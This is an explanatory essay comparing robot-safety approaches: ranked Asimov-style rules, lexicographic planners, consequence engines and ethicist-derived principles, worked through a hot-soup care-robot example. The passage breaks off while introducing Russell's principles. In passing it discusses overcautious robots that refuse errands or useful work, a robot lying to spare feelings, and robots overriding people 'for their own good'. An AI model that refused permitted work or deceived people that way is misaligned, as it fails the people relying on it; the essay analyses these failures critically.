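# Comparing approaches to keeping robots safe: rules, principles, developmental learning and affective design

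## What robot safety requires, and the four proposals

Robot safety is the work of keeping robots from injuring people and damaging things. For most of its history, engineers did this by putting industrial arms behind fences, limiting their speed and force, and making them switch off when somebody came within reach. Robots now also work in homes and hospitals, among people who move about freely and ask for things in ordinary language, and some of these robots work out for themselves how to carry out a request. Nobody can list in advance every situation that such a robot will meet. Proposals for making it safe fall into four families: give the robot ranked rules, give it (or its builders) principles, raise it step by step as people raise a child, or build into it something that works like feeling. What each proposal requires of the robot depends on how the robot turns what it sees into movement.

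### From camera to motor

In July 2026 Google DeepMind showed a humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2, carrying out a request to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. Cameras supply the robot with images of the room, and sensors in its joints report where its limbs are. The images and the request go to an orchestrator, the reasoning model that plans the task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the orchestrator observes the room, works out the steps, passes them on for execution and tracks progress until the task is done. The orchestrator is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks.

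The orchestrator acts through other programs, which developers connect to it as "tools" (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The most important tool is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In the version that Google DeepMind (2025) presented, the orchestrator gave the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step, something like "pick up the watering can". Motor controllers then drive the joints and correct them many times a second. Older robots follow much the same order of stages, but with a hand-written planner and controller instead of two large models.

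The protective stop works alongside this chain. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between machines, defines it as an interruption that lets motion cease for safeguarding purposes and keeps the program logic, so that the robot can resume where it left off. An orchestrator can also order a halt. Hansen and Xu report that theirs halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. However, such a halt depends on a model noticing the person, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the same feature in the previous generation was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A stop also cannot always cut the power, because a self-balancing robot may fall over without it. ISO, the international standards body, has a draft standard for such robots.

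All this reasoning takes time, and a robot's surroundings can change in the meantime. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models as controllers of an agent navigating simulated city streets. On the most crowded routes, it compared trips in which the simulation paused while the model computed its next move with trips in which the simulation kept running. The agents reached their destination about equally often (91.3% and 94.1% of the time), but collisions rose from 3.31 to 40.68 per trip, a factor of 12.3, and roughly five in six of them happened while the model was still computing. This factor should not be applied to real robots, because the prompts differed somewhat between the two conditions and a collision in a simulated crowd is not an injury. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions rose further, to 62.0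 per trip.

This matters a good deal for a robot that looks after frail people. Hansen and Xu report that when their model locates a critical event in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average. That may be accurate enough for pouring coffee, but someone who loses their balance hits the floor in about the same time.

### Physical and semantic safety

Physical safety means avoiding injury from contact, force, speed, heat or a falling machine, regardless of the task's purpose. A robot is physically safer if it slows down near people and limits how hard its arm can press, and it can do both without understanding what it is carrying or why.

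Semantic safety means avoiding harm that can be recognized only by understanding the situation. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give everyday examples: a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to a person with a nut allergy, or point a knife at someone. A robot could set the peanuts down gently and still harm the person. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, observe that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still place an electronic device in water. They show a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, dropping a phone into a bowl of water.

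Semantic safety is hard because the same act can be appropriate in one setting and dangerous in another. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a robot being told to grasp a chainsaw and cut the leg of a table. This may be exactly right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same point in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) with hot water, which may go into a mug but not onto a hand. Chatbot developers, he says, could make a lot of progress by teaching their models to refuse requests that are harmful nearly everywhere, such as instructions for building a bomb, but a robot that refused to handle hot water would be useless in a kitchen.

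Builders therefore combine the two sorts of protection in layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on Google DeepMind's earlier robot models, describes layers that range from reasoning about the meaning of an action to low-level collision avoidance. Google DeepMind adds operational safeguards and compares all these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a hazard must pass through every slice to cause harm. The comparison works for hazards that any layer can safely block, but less well when safety requires the robot to act, because each added layer can also prevent it from helping.

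### When stopping does harm

Many factory robots shut down as soon as a human comes near. A member of the robotics group at the University of Hertfordshire, writing in The Conversation, points out that this quick fix fails for a self-driving car that has to move to avoid a collision, and for a care robot that has to catch an old person who falls. To catch someone, the robot must approach quickly and take hold of their body with some force, so a rule against fast contact with people would also rule out the catch.

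Alexander Robey, first author of the research that GRASP Lab reports, says that it was often enough for robots to shut down at preset limits because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Shutting down made sense where it did no harm, but in a home the robot may be the only help within reach. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build ethical considerations into machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) argue that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, in response to those who would keep a machine from acting wherever people disagree about the right thing to do.

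Engineers at MIT have built a robot called E-BAR that follows a person from behind with a pair of handlebars, and its arms can inflate airbags to catch someone who begins to fall. Falls are the leading cause of injury among adults 65 and over, according to MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand*. But a human operates E-BAR by remote control, and its designers did not give the airbag system a way to predict falls. They have solved much of the mechanical problem, but not the one that concerns the four proposals, which is how the robot itself should decide whether to catch someone when it also has reasons not to.

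### The four families

**Ranked rules** have a strict order of priority, and a lower rule applies only when the higher ones don't settle what to do. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example. Ranked rules are appealing because anyone can read the list and see which rule is supposed to take priority, but someone or something still has to decide what counts as "harm" in a given situation.

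**Principles** are general considerations or aims that have to be weighed or interpreted, whereas a rule forbids a specific act. Some principles apply to the robot. The Hertfordshire group, for example, wants a robot to preserve people's ability to affect their situation, as well as its own, so it would generally avoid pushing a person but could still push one out of the way of a falling object. Other principles apply to the people who design, sell and run robots, and don't rely on the robot's own judgement.

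In **developmental learning**, a robot with a body acquires skills and norms step by step, as a child does, through trial and error, imitation and teaching. Proponents doubt that anyone can write down good conduct in full, and point out that people don't learn it from a document. The robot is supposed to learn caution around hot soup from experience with hot things and from people who warn it about them.

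**Affective design** gives a robot internal states that function like feelings such as pain, guilt or empathy. For instance, a designer might make someone else's distress worsen the robot's own internal state, so that the robot can improve that state by helping. Such states can change the robot's behaviour whether or not it feels anything.

These families can also be classified by an older scheme from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to building machines that act as if they were moral agents. According to a review of Wallach and Allen's later book, *Moral Machines*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, top-down designs attempt to program ethical theories directly into robots, bottom-up designs rely on artificial evolution or machine learning, and hybrids do some of both. Ranked rules and most principles are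 top-down, while developmental learning is bottom-up. Affective design is harder to classify, because the designer chooses the robot's internal states but may let the robot learn how to respond to them.

Robot constitutions are also hard to classify as top-down or bottom-up. They are lists of rules or principles in ordinary language that developers place in the prompt of the model directing a robot. Sermanet and colleagues had models generate such rules from images of everyday scenes and from hospital injury reports, so rules produced bottom-up govern the robot from the top down. It therefore seems best to ask separately where a robot's norms come from and what form they take when it acts. Colin Allen himself thought that moral agency needs both directions. In a 2010 volume on unmanned systems from the Austrian Ministry of Defence, he described it as a hybrid of processes that often run on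 different time scales, with an agent asking some questions before it acts and returning to others afterwards in the hope of responding better next time. He added that designs this sophisticated were a long way off.

### Three tests

The comparison applies three tests to each proposal, because an attractive proposal may still be useless to someone building a robot. The first test is feasibility, meaning whether anyone can build the proposed system with the sensors, data and computing time that a robot really has. A method that needs ten seconds to assess a fall fails this test, even if its assessment is excellent.

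The second test is how an approach fails, since every approach will sometimes go wrong. A robot may freeze, cause an accident by following an instruction literally, or learn the wrong lesson from its teacher. Some of these faults are much easier than others to discover before somebody gets hurt.

The last test is what kind of argument proponents give for expecting their approach to succeed. Some argue by deduction that, given certain rules and a description of the situation, the robot cannot choose a particular act. Such a proof is only as reliable as the description. Others, such as Xu and colleagues, cite experiments, and the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the trial resembles the home or street where the robot will work. Still others argue by analogy with humans, who mostly come to treat others acceptably through upbringing and empathy. That argument depends on whether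 the machine shares whatever makes this work in people. The abstract of *Artificial morality* notes that different strategies call for different criteria of success. A single score for all four families would therefore be misleading, but we can still ask whether the kind of argument given for each could support its claim.

### The running case

An example makes the proposals easier to compare. A care robot is carrying a bowl of hot soup through its owner's home, and the owner has told it to keep away. The owner starts to fall. The robot can stand still (option A), drop the soup and catch the owner (option B), or put the soup down before going to help, by which time it may well be too late (option C).

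| | Fracture | Scald | Damage to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stand still | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| B: drop the soup and catch | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| C: put the soup down first | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Weight of the harm | 10 | 2 | 2 |

All of these numbers are invented so that each proposal can be applied to the same facts. The owner may suffer a fracture or a scald, but not both, and the robot can be damaged whether or not the owner is injured. The last row gives the weight of each outcome. A fracture counts five times as much as a scald, and a scald counts the same as damage to the robot.

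Many people would dispute that last equation because they think a burn on a person and a dent in a machine do not belong on one scale, and a robot with a strict ranking of rules would never put them on one. The owner's order is also open to interpretation, since someone who says "keep away" to a robot with hot soup may have been thinking of the soup and not of falling. The case also assumes that the robot knows the probabilities at the moment the fall begins, which real robots do not.

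## Ranked rules, from Asimov's laws to working robots

Isaac Asimov devised the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the science fiction editor John W. Campbell and first published them in his short story *Runaround* (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second. In 1985 Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which gives humanity as a whole the same protection the First Law gives individuals. It ranks above the other three, so a robot may break the First Law to obey it.

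Asimov drew his plots from the gaps in his laws. The information technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as thought experiments about a design and asked whether such laws could control real machines. Engineers keep coming back to the idea. Sermanet and colleagues put the laws into a model's prompt as one of their robot constitutions, and *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) presents a device meant to prevent dual use, in which people turn a civilian robot to harmful ends.

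### The case for a strict order

Dennis and Fisher (2024) note in *Specifying Agent Ethics* that, according to supporters, readable rules let the people a system affects inspect and approve its values and their order. Nobody can do that with the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

A strict ranking also settles some cases in advance. The robot must refuse an order to injure someone, however urgent the order is or however much good obeying it would do. As Clarke points out, this would stop anyone from using a robot as a tool for battery or murder. A robot that weighs harms against benefits gives no such assurance, since a big enough benefit can outweigh any harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the off switch. If complying with a shutdown instruction ranks strictly above helping with the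 task, no task can be valuable enough to justify ignoring the switch.

When a robot with ranked rules does something strange, an investigator can ask which rule caused it. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov* that simple rules can also produce an immediate response when a child runs into traffic and there is no time for a cost-benefit analysis. Asimov's laws also treat people as equals. Clarke observes that they give a robot's owner no more protection than a stranger, whereas companies normally design information technology to benefit whoever owns it.

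### How a strict ranking compares two options

Mathematicians call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Each option x has a list of scores r₁(x), r₂(x), r₃(x), one for each law, where lower is better. Option x beats option y if x has the lower score at the first place where their lists differ, meaning that there is some k for which rₖ(x) < rₖ(y), while rᵢ(x) = rᵢ(y) for every i < k.

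The definition also applies to robots that learn by trial and error. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent receives several reward signals. It looks for the behaviors that earn the most of the first reward, then looks only among those for the ones that earn the most of the second. The paper uses Asimov's laws as the example of a task that designers cannot easily express as a single reward.

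A weighted sum of the scores, with a very large weight on the first, can replace a strict ranking as long as the scores come in steps. If a robot measures every risk in whole percentage points, a weight of 101 on injury makes a one-point risk of injury outweigh certain damage to the robot. If it measures in tenths of a point, the weight has to exceed 1,000. On a continuous scale no weight is large enough, and *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) cites a stronger result, that no single score of any kind can reproduce a strict ranking of two continuous quantities.

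To see why, suppose such a score existed. At each level of injury risk, it would have to leave a gap between an option that wrecks the robot and one that leaves it intact, and the gaps for different levels could not overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the gaps cannot all fit. *Lexicographic Descent*, which deals with self-driving cars and other systems whose designers already rank their rules, avoids the problem by changing the weights step by step during the computation.

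Strict ranking has a drawback that follows from its definition. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that a lexicographic objective prefers an infinitesimal gain on the first priority to a large gain on the second.

### Asimov's own robot does not rank its laws

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. It doesn't come back, and they find it running in circles around the pool. There is a danger at the pool that grows as Speedy gets closer. The engineers gave their order without much emphasis, and Speedy has an unusually strong drive to protect itself. One of them explains the behaviour in a passage that the blog post *I, Robot, Part Three* (2012) reproduces: "Rule 3 drives him back, Rule 2 drives him forward".

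Speedy circles the pool because each law acts on it with a variable force. Under a strict ranking, the Second Law would override the Third, and since nobody's safety seems to be at stake, Speedy would walk straight to the pool and take the damage. Suppose instead that the order pulls with a constant force of 2 and the danger pushes back with a force of 20/d at a distance of d metres. The two forces balance at 10 metres. The push grows as Speedy approaches and weakens as it moves away, so Speedy always returns to that distance. A more emphatic order, with a force of 4, would have brought it to within 5 metres.

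The rescue follows the same logic. According to the fan encyclopedia on Fandom, one of the engineers deliberately exposes himself to the deadly heat of the surface, and the First Law takes over at once. The story shows a deadlock between weighted rules, so it doesn't prove that ranked rules lead to deadlock. Asimov later moved further from strict ranking. Clarke quotes a novel in which the Third Law has become "distinctly stronger in comparison to the Second Law" on some planets, and harm through action generally outweighs harm through passivity.

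### The care robot and the soup

Suppose a robot applies a strict ranking to the case of the falling owner, and the First Law requires it to minimise the chance that the owner suffers any injury. For option B, this chance is 5% + 20% = 25%, since a fracture and a scald cannot both happen.

| | First Law: chance of any injury | Second Law: disobeys "keep away" | Third Law: chance of damage to the robot |
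|---|---|---|---|
| A: stand still | 30% | no | 0% |
| B: drop the soup and catch | 25% | yes | 50% |
| C: put the soup down first | 25% | yes | 0% |

The First Law eliminates A and leaves B and C tied. They remain tied under the Second Law, because both involve approaching the owner and so disobey the order. The robot then chooses C under the Third Law, because C keeps it intact. In a hundred such falls, C would lead to 25 fractures, while B would lead to 5 fractures, 20 scalds and 50 damaged robots. Although the ranking was supposed to put people first, the robot's own safety determines how many people break a bone.

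The fault lies in how this First Law measures harm, which a designer can change. With the weights from the running case, harm to the owner comes to 3.0 for A, 0.9 for B (0.05 × 10 + 0.20 × 2) and 2.5 for C, so the robot makes the catch. But the weights then decide everything within the First Law, and the ranking only excludes damage to the robot. The designer could instead split the First Law and rank fractures above scalds. This also selects B, but such a robot would scald any number of people to make one fracture slightly less likely. A third option is to follow Asimov's later novels and rank harm that the robot causes above harm that it allows. The spilled soup then rules out B, and the robot chooses C because it allows fewer fractures than A. These are all recognisably versions of the First Law, but they differ on whether the robot should catch someone who is falling.

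B and C tie under the First Law, leaving the Third Law to decide, only because the chance of a scald was set at exactly 20%. At 19.9%, B would win on the First Law alone, and at 20.1%, C would. A real robot estimates such risks from camera images and would almost never find two of them equal, so the lower laws would almost never affect its decisions. Even fetching a glass of water involves a very small risk of bumping into somebody, and a robot that strictly minimises injury would refuse the errand if staying put were safer by one part in a million.

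An obvious repair is to treat small differences in injury risk as ties. If the robot ignores differences of up to 4 percentage points, the First Law still rules out A and the robot chooses C. If it ignores differences of up to 5 points, the First Law permits all three options, so the Second Law decides, and the robot obeys the order and watches the owner fall. A one-point change in a threshold that somebody had to choose therefore determines whether the robot helps late or not at all, and no threshold makes it choose B.

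Tolerances can also make the preferences circular. For example, three options might have injury risks of 20%, 24% and 28%, with a tolerance of 5 points and a lower law that favours the riskier option in each pair. The 28% option beats the 24% option, and the 24% option beats the 20% option, because both differences are small enough to ignore. But the 20% option beats the 28% option, because the 8-point difference exceeds the tolerance. A designer can avoid the circle by keeping every option within 5 points of the safest one and applying the lower law to those. The robot then picks the 24% option. However, if the 20% option becomes unavailable, the robot switches to the 28% option, even though the remaining two options haven't changed.

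### Conditions that a planner may not break

The problem of continuous risk doesn't arise for rules that an action either breaks or doesn't break. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) builds such rules into a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Its main example is a software agent that is told to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

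They defined two kinds of condition. Under "dont-disturb", if something is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false at any point. Under "restore", which is weaker, the agent may disturb something along the way but must put it right by the end, for instance by compressing files again after reading them. A dont-disturb condition always overrides the user's goal, and the goal always overrides restore conditions, so the agent will leave something unrestored if the task requires it but will not destroy anything that a dont-disturb condition protects.

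Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each condition. If it finds a possible violation, it has four options. It can establish that the effect was already true at the start and so changes nothing ("disavow"). If the harmful effect occurs only under certain circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances ("confront"). It can add a step that makes the action harmless ("evade"), such as copying the document to tape before deleting it. Otherwise it has to "refuse" the action and look for another way. The check takes little computation, since the amount grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition.

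Dont-disturb conditions also can never contradict one another. They only forbid the agent to make things worse, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. This answers the worry that laws conflict, but it depends on leaving out the half of the First Law that makes inaction a violation. Weld and Etzioni considered adding that half, which they called vigilance. They thought users would find it extremely annoying, and that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

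Asimov had already written a story about a First Law without its second half, which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. In Clarke's retelling, such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it was quick and strong enough to catch the weight in time, and the law would then allow it to let the weight fall.

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Under the last assumption, the care robot's owner cannot fall. If a designer included the fall anyway and listed "the owner is not scalded" as a dont-disturb condition, the planner would reject B because of the soup, and with "keep away" as its goal it would choose A. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right formalisation. They subtitled the paper "a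 call to arms" and ended it by asking how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### A robot that simulates what happens next

Twenty years later, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), working in Bristol and Berlin, took up the half of the First Law that the planner had left out. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, they gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings to test each possible action before the robot carries one out. The engine runs alongside the normal controller and, as Winfield explained on Robohub, blocks actions with bad results but doesn't choose the robot's actions.

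To illustrate the logic, the three researchers imagine a robot and a person near a hole in the ground and rate the outcomes from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the least danger to the person, which here means going right and risking a collision. This ranks the First Law strictly above the Third and leaves out the Second. The scale is coarse enough that ties occur often enough for the Third Law to matter, and in this case three of the four actions score 10.

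For the experiments, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small robots made for teaching, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One of them, the A-robot, had the consequence engine. Others stood in for humans and drove straight ahead, unable to detect the hole. Every half second the engine simulated about 30 possible actions, each up to 10 seconds into the future. The simulation ran on a laptop, and an external tracking system supplied each robot's position. The researchers had programmed the map in advance, so the A-robot could not have responded to a change in the arena.

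On its own, the A-robot avoided the hole every time. When one human proxy headed for the hole, the A-robot left its route in every run and got in the way, so the proxy's collision avoidance turned the proxy aside. The A-robot then went on to its goal. In the third trial, two proxies approached the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the A-robot rescued at least one proxy in 19 (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it rescued both, and rescued neither in 14. The paper details one run in which the robot tried to reach both, missed both, and then turned round and continued towards its goal. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, describes another failed run in which the robot dithered.

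The robot was caught between balanced forces, as Speedy was, but this time both came from a single law. For the physical robot, Winfield and colleagues had replaced the simple table with attracting forces, one towards the goal and a stronger one towards any proxy in danger, so two proxies in equal danger pulled equally hard. The successes were due to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, and sometimes the engine detected one danger half a second before the other. A rule such as "help the one on the left" would have ended the dithering, but the researchers chose not to add one because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, which were not for engineers to supply. That is a fair point about responsibility, but saving one of two people at random is clearly better than saving nobody, and a designer can program that without knowing which of them matters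 more.

Although Asimov worded his laws as duties, this robot judges actions by their results. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield says this approach is more practical because a simulation can estimate consequences, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

### All three laws on a humanoid

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) added the Second Law in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. They used two NAO robots, humanoids that can walk, speak and recognise speech, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two target locations, one designated dangerous. The red NAO stood in for a human, and the blue one had an "ethical layer" that simulated a handful of options about once a second.

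Four experiments tested the order of the laws, and the paper plots five trials of each. When the blue NAO robot was heading for the dangerous location and nobody else was at risk, it turned to the safe location. When the red robot had ordered it to the dangerous location, it walked straight up to the danger, unlike Speedy in the same situation. When the red robot was walking into danger, the blue robot intercepted it, getting closer to the danger than the robot it was protecting. In the last experiment, the red robot was again walking into danger, but the blue robot was under orders to go elsewhere. It intercepted the red robot first, then carried out the order.

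These results match the laws, but the blue robot produces them with a single score and a threshold. It converts the red robot's predicted distance from the danger into a safety value between 0 and 1. If the value is above 0.75, the option's score depends on the blue robot's own safety and on whether it obeys. Otherwise, the score is the red robot's safety value. The blue robot overrides its current course only if the best option leads by at least 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield say that they chose the two numbers in the conversion arbitrarily, and that other values gave similar results. With their numbers, 0.75 corresponds to a distance of about 36 centimetres, so the blue robot considers orders when the red robot's predicted distance is 37 centimetres but not when it is 35.

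The formula guarantees that the Second Law takes priority over the Third, because obeying an order instead of ignoring it changes the score by more than the robot's own safety ever can. It does not guarantee that the First Law takes priority. If the robot could protect the human only by disobeying an order and standing right at the dangerous spot, that option would get a negative score. Letting the human walk into the danger would get a small positive score, so the robot would let it happen. This case can be worked out from the formula, but none of the four experiments tested it. Five successful trials of each experiment therefore provide little evidence about what the robot would do in it.

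Neither robot could have caught the owner as they fell. A fall takes about a second, long enough for the e-puck's engine to run two rounds of simulation and the NAO's ethical layer to run one. The blue NAO's top speed was 8 centimetres per second, and the red one walked at less than half that speed so that the blue one had time to intercept it.

### Clarke's objections and the replies

Clarke's list of weaknesses in Asimov's laws, drawn from the fiction, includes some of the failures seen in these robots. Two decades before the e-pucks deadlocked, he described deadlock within a single law, where two humans are in equal danger and the robot cannot protect both. He proposed programming robots to recognise a deadlock and then choose arbitrarily, as Asimov's later robots do. This is a good remedy for exact ties and would have helped in most of the 14 failed runs.

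His objection to vague terms is harder to meet. In one story, a robot far stronger than any human follows an order to pull a bar "firmly" and bends it, ruining the mechanism the bar controls. In another, a mind-reading robot concludes that the truth would hurt people and tells them what they want to hear. Someone also has to program in a definition of "human", and a narrow one leaves some people unprotected. Builders have responded by deliberately narrowing the terms, defining harm as deleting a file without a backup, or as ending up in a hole. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot's model of people needs to be only as rich as the robot's abilities and field of use require.

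For a machine with one job this is reasonable, but it makes compliance easy to claim. The rescue-robot researcher Robin Murphy recalls, in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, someone telling the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding heat sources, so it would have avoided a radiator too.

Clarke also argues that applying the laws requires the judgement they were meant to replace. A robot often cannot act without some risk to somebody, so it has to decide how much risk is tolerable. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches up a girl at full speed to save her from a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which the First Law would forbid if taken literally. The laws give no way to compare a likely minor harm with an unlikely serious one, as in the choice between a scald and a fracture. They also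 don't cover harm that a robot cannot foresee. For example, if one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it, they can poison someone without either of them knowing.

A consequence engine partly addresses this by forecasting outcomes, whereas the laws only refer to "harm". Someone still has to specify how bad each outcome is. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, think it is probably impossible to anticipate and hard-code acceptable behaviour for every trade-off. They note that Winfield's system strongly resembles a kind of machine learning in which an agent plans with a model of its surroundings, and they expect learning to replace much of the hard-coding. Kuipers is sympathetic to quick rules but thinks that no fixed set is adequate and that robots have to revise their rules in response to feedback.

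Adding rules creates new problems. To make Asimov's robots behave as they do in the stories, Clarke had to add a law that no robot may act unless the laws govern its actions, another about carrying out programmed duties, and another against building robots that are exempt. He doubted that even this set would always be enough. The Zeroth Law is the most troubling addition. In the stories, it leads robots to manage human affairs for people's own good. Under a strict ranking, the slightest difference in risk to humanity would also outweigh the life of the person in front of the robot. Almost any act might make such a difference, so the robot would hardly ever apply the First Law.

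A long list of ranked rules need not be a problem for a machine, which can work through a hundred as easily as three, but a human reader loses the overview. Even short lists can mislead. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home whose rules came from the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids bringing about something good by means of something bad. The designers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Then they set up a fire at night, when people could see to leave only with the lights on. Turning on the lights counted as a slightly bad means to a good end, so the house did not evacuate the residents.

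These rules were unranked conditions to satisfy, but the case weakens the claim that people can approve what they can read. Every line of the model was simple, and Dennis and Fisher believe that many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. The designers could not at first agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights, which would allow the evacuation. They also want developers to test whether such a system chooses to evacuate in every fire, day or night, whatever else is happening in the house.

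## Principles that the robot itself weighs or pursues

The smart home in Dennis and Fisher's example left its residents in the dark during a fire because its rules forbade even a slightly bad means to a good end. A system that weighed the residents' safety against the cost of electricity would have turned on the lights. Unlike strict rules, weighing prevents a trivial drawback from blocking something important, but somebody has to decide how much each consideration counts. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, derive this from ethicists' verdicts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to learn it from the people they serve. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, of the Hertfordshire group, try to avoid the question by giving the robot a quantity to maximise.

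### Learning a principle from ethicists

Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take her medicine, and she refuses. The robot can accept her refusal or notify an overseer, such as her doctor. According to the Andersons, the robot has a duty to let her benefit from the medicine, a duty to prevent the harm that might follow from not taking it, and a duty to respect her autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties because each holds unless a weightier one overrides it.

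In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) present a program that turns ethicists' verdicts on such cases into a decision principle. An ethicist compares two actions, says which is better, and names the features that matter. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

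The worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver pulls into a clear lane to get around an obstacle. The ethicist would leave the driver in control, which scores 2 points higher than taking over on respect for the driver's autonomy and the same on everything else. In another case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason. The ethicist wants the car to take over, which scores 2 points higher on staying in lane and 2 points lower on autonomy.

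The program starts with a principle so general that it prefers every action to every other. It then raises the minimum score differences until the principle no longer accepts the reverse of any of the ethicist's verdicts. If this also excludes a correct verdict, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. After the obstacle case, the principle prefers any action that is no more than 1 point worse for autonomy. The drifting case doesn't fit, since taking control is 2 points worse. The program therefore ends up with two clauses, and prefers an action if it is either at least 1 point better for lane-keeping, or no more than 1 point worse for both lane-keeping and autonomy. Computer scientists call this method inductive logic programming. Its main attraction is that anyone who questions a decision can look up the clause behind it and the cases that produced the clause.

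The principle derived from six driving cases has five alternative clauses, which can contradict each other. If a car can either stay in its lane and hit somebody or swerve and miss them, one clause ranks staying higher because it scores better for lane-keeping. Another ranks swerving higher because it scores better for preventing imminent harm, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect more cases to refine the principle. A verdict on this case would remove the contradiction, but somebody would first have to identify the case.

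A weighted sum can't produce this kind of contradiction. With a weight of 3 for preventing harm, 2 for lane-keeping and 1 for each of the other duties, it reproduces all six verdicts and also makes the car swerve. Anderson and Anderson reject weighted sums because, in earlier work on medical ethics, they proved that fixed weights cannot capture the relations between duties. That may well be true of medical decisions, but a weighted sum is enough for their driving example.

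### How well the learned principles did

For medication reminding, the program learned its principle from only four cases. Anderson and Anderson tested this principle together with those for driving, search and rescue, and deciding whether a health worker should press a patient who refuses treatment. Of their 28 questions, 17 repeated training cases and 11 were new. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's.

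One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. That figure also mixes the new questions with the more numerous training cases, for which the program had already been given the right answer. The 17 disagreements concerned 11 of the questions, and the program never had a majority of the ethicists against it. The results are decent evidence that ethicists agree about cases of this kind, but much weaker evidence that a principle learned from four cases will handle the fifth correctly.

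The Andersons have also used GenEth to develop a principle for a Nao robot in eldercare. Besides reminding patients, the robot can recharge, look for tasks, engage with a patient, warn one who won't comply, or notify an overseer. They think even basic choices like these have an ethical side, since a robot that stays active uses more energy and wears out sooner. The robot uses the principle to rank its possible actions and takes one of the best.

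The principle includes neither time nor probability. Anderson and Anderson suggest leaving both to the components that work out each action's scores. This may be sensible when a patient has missed a pill, but when someone is falling, nearly all of the difficulty is in estimating how likely each injury is and how long each action takes.

### Serving preferences that the robot does not know

Russell doubts that anyone can completely and correctly specify what a machine should aim for. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* instead proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell leaves it to engineers to turn these principles into working systems. *You can't fetch the coffee if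 you're dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the principles as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws to hard-code.

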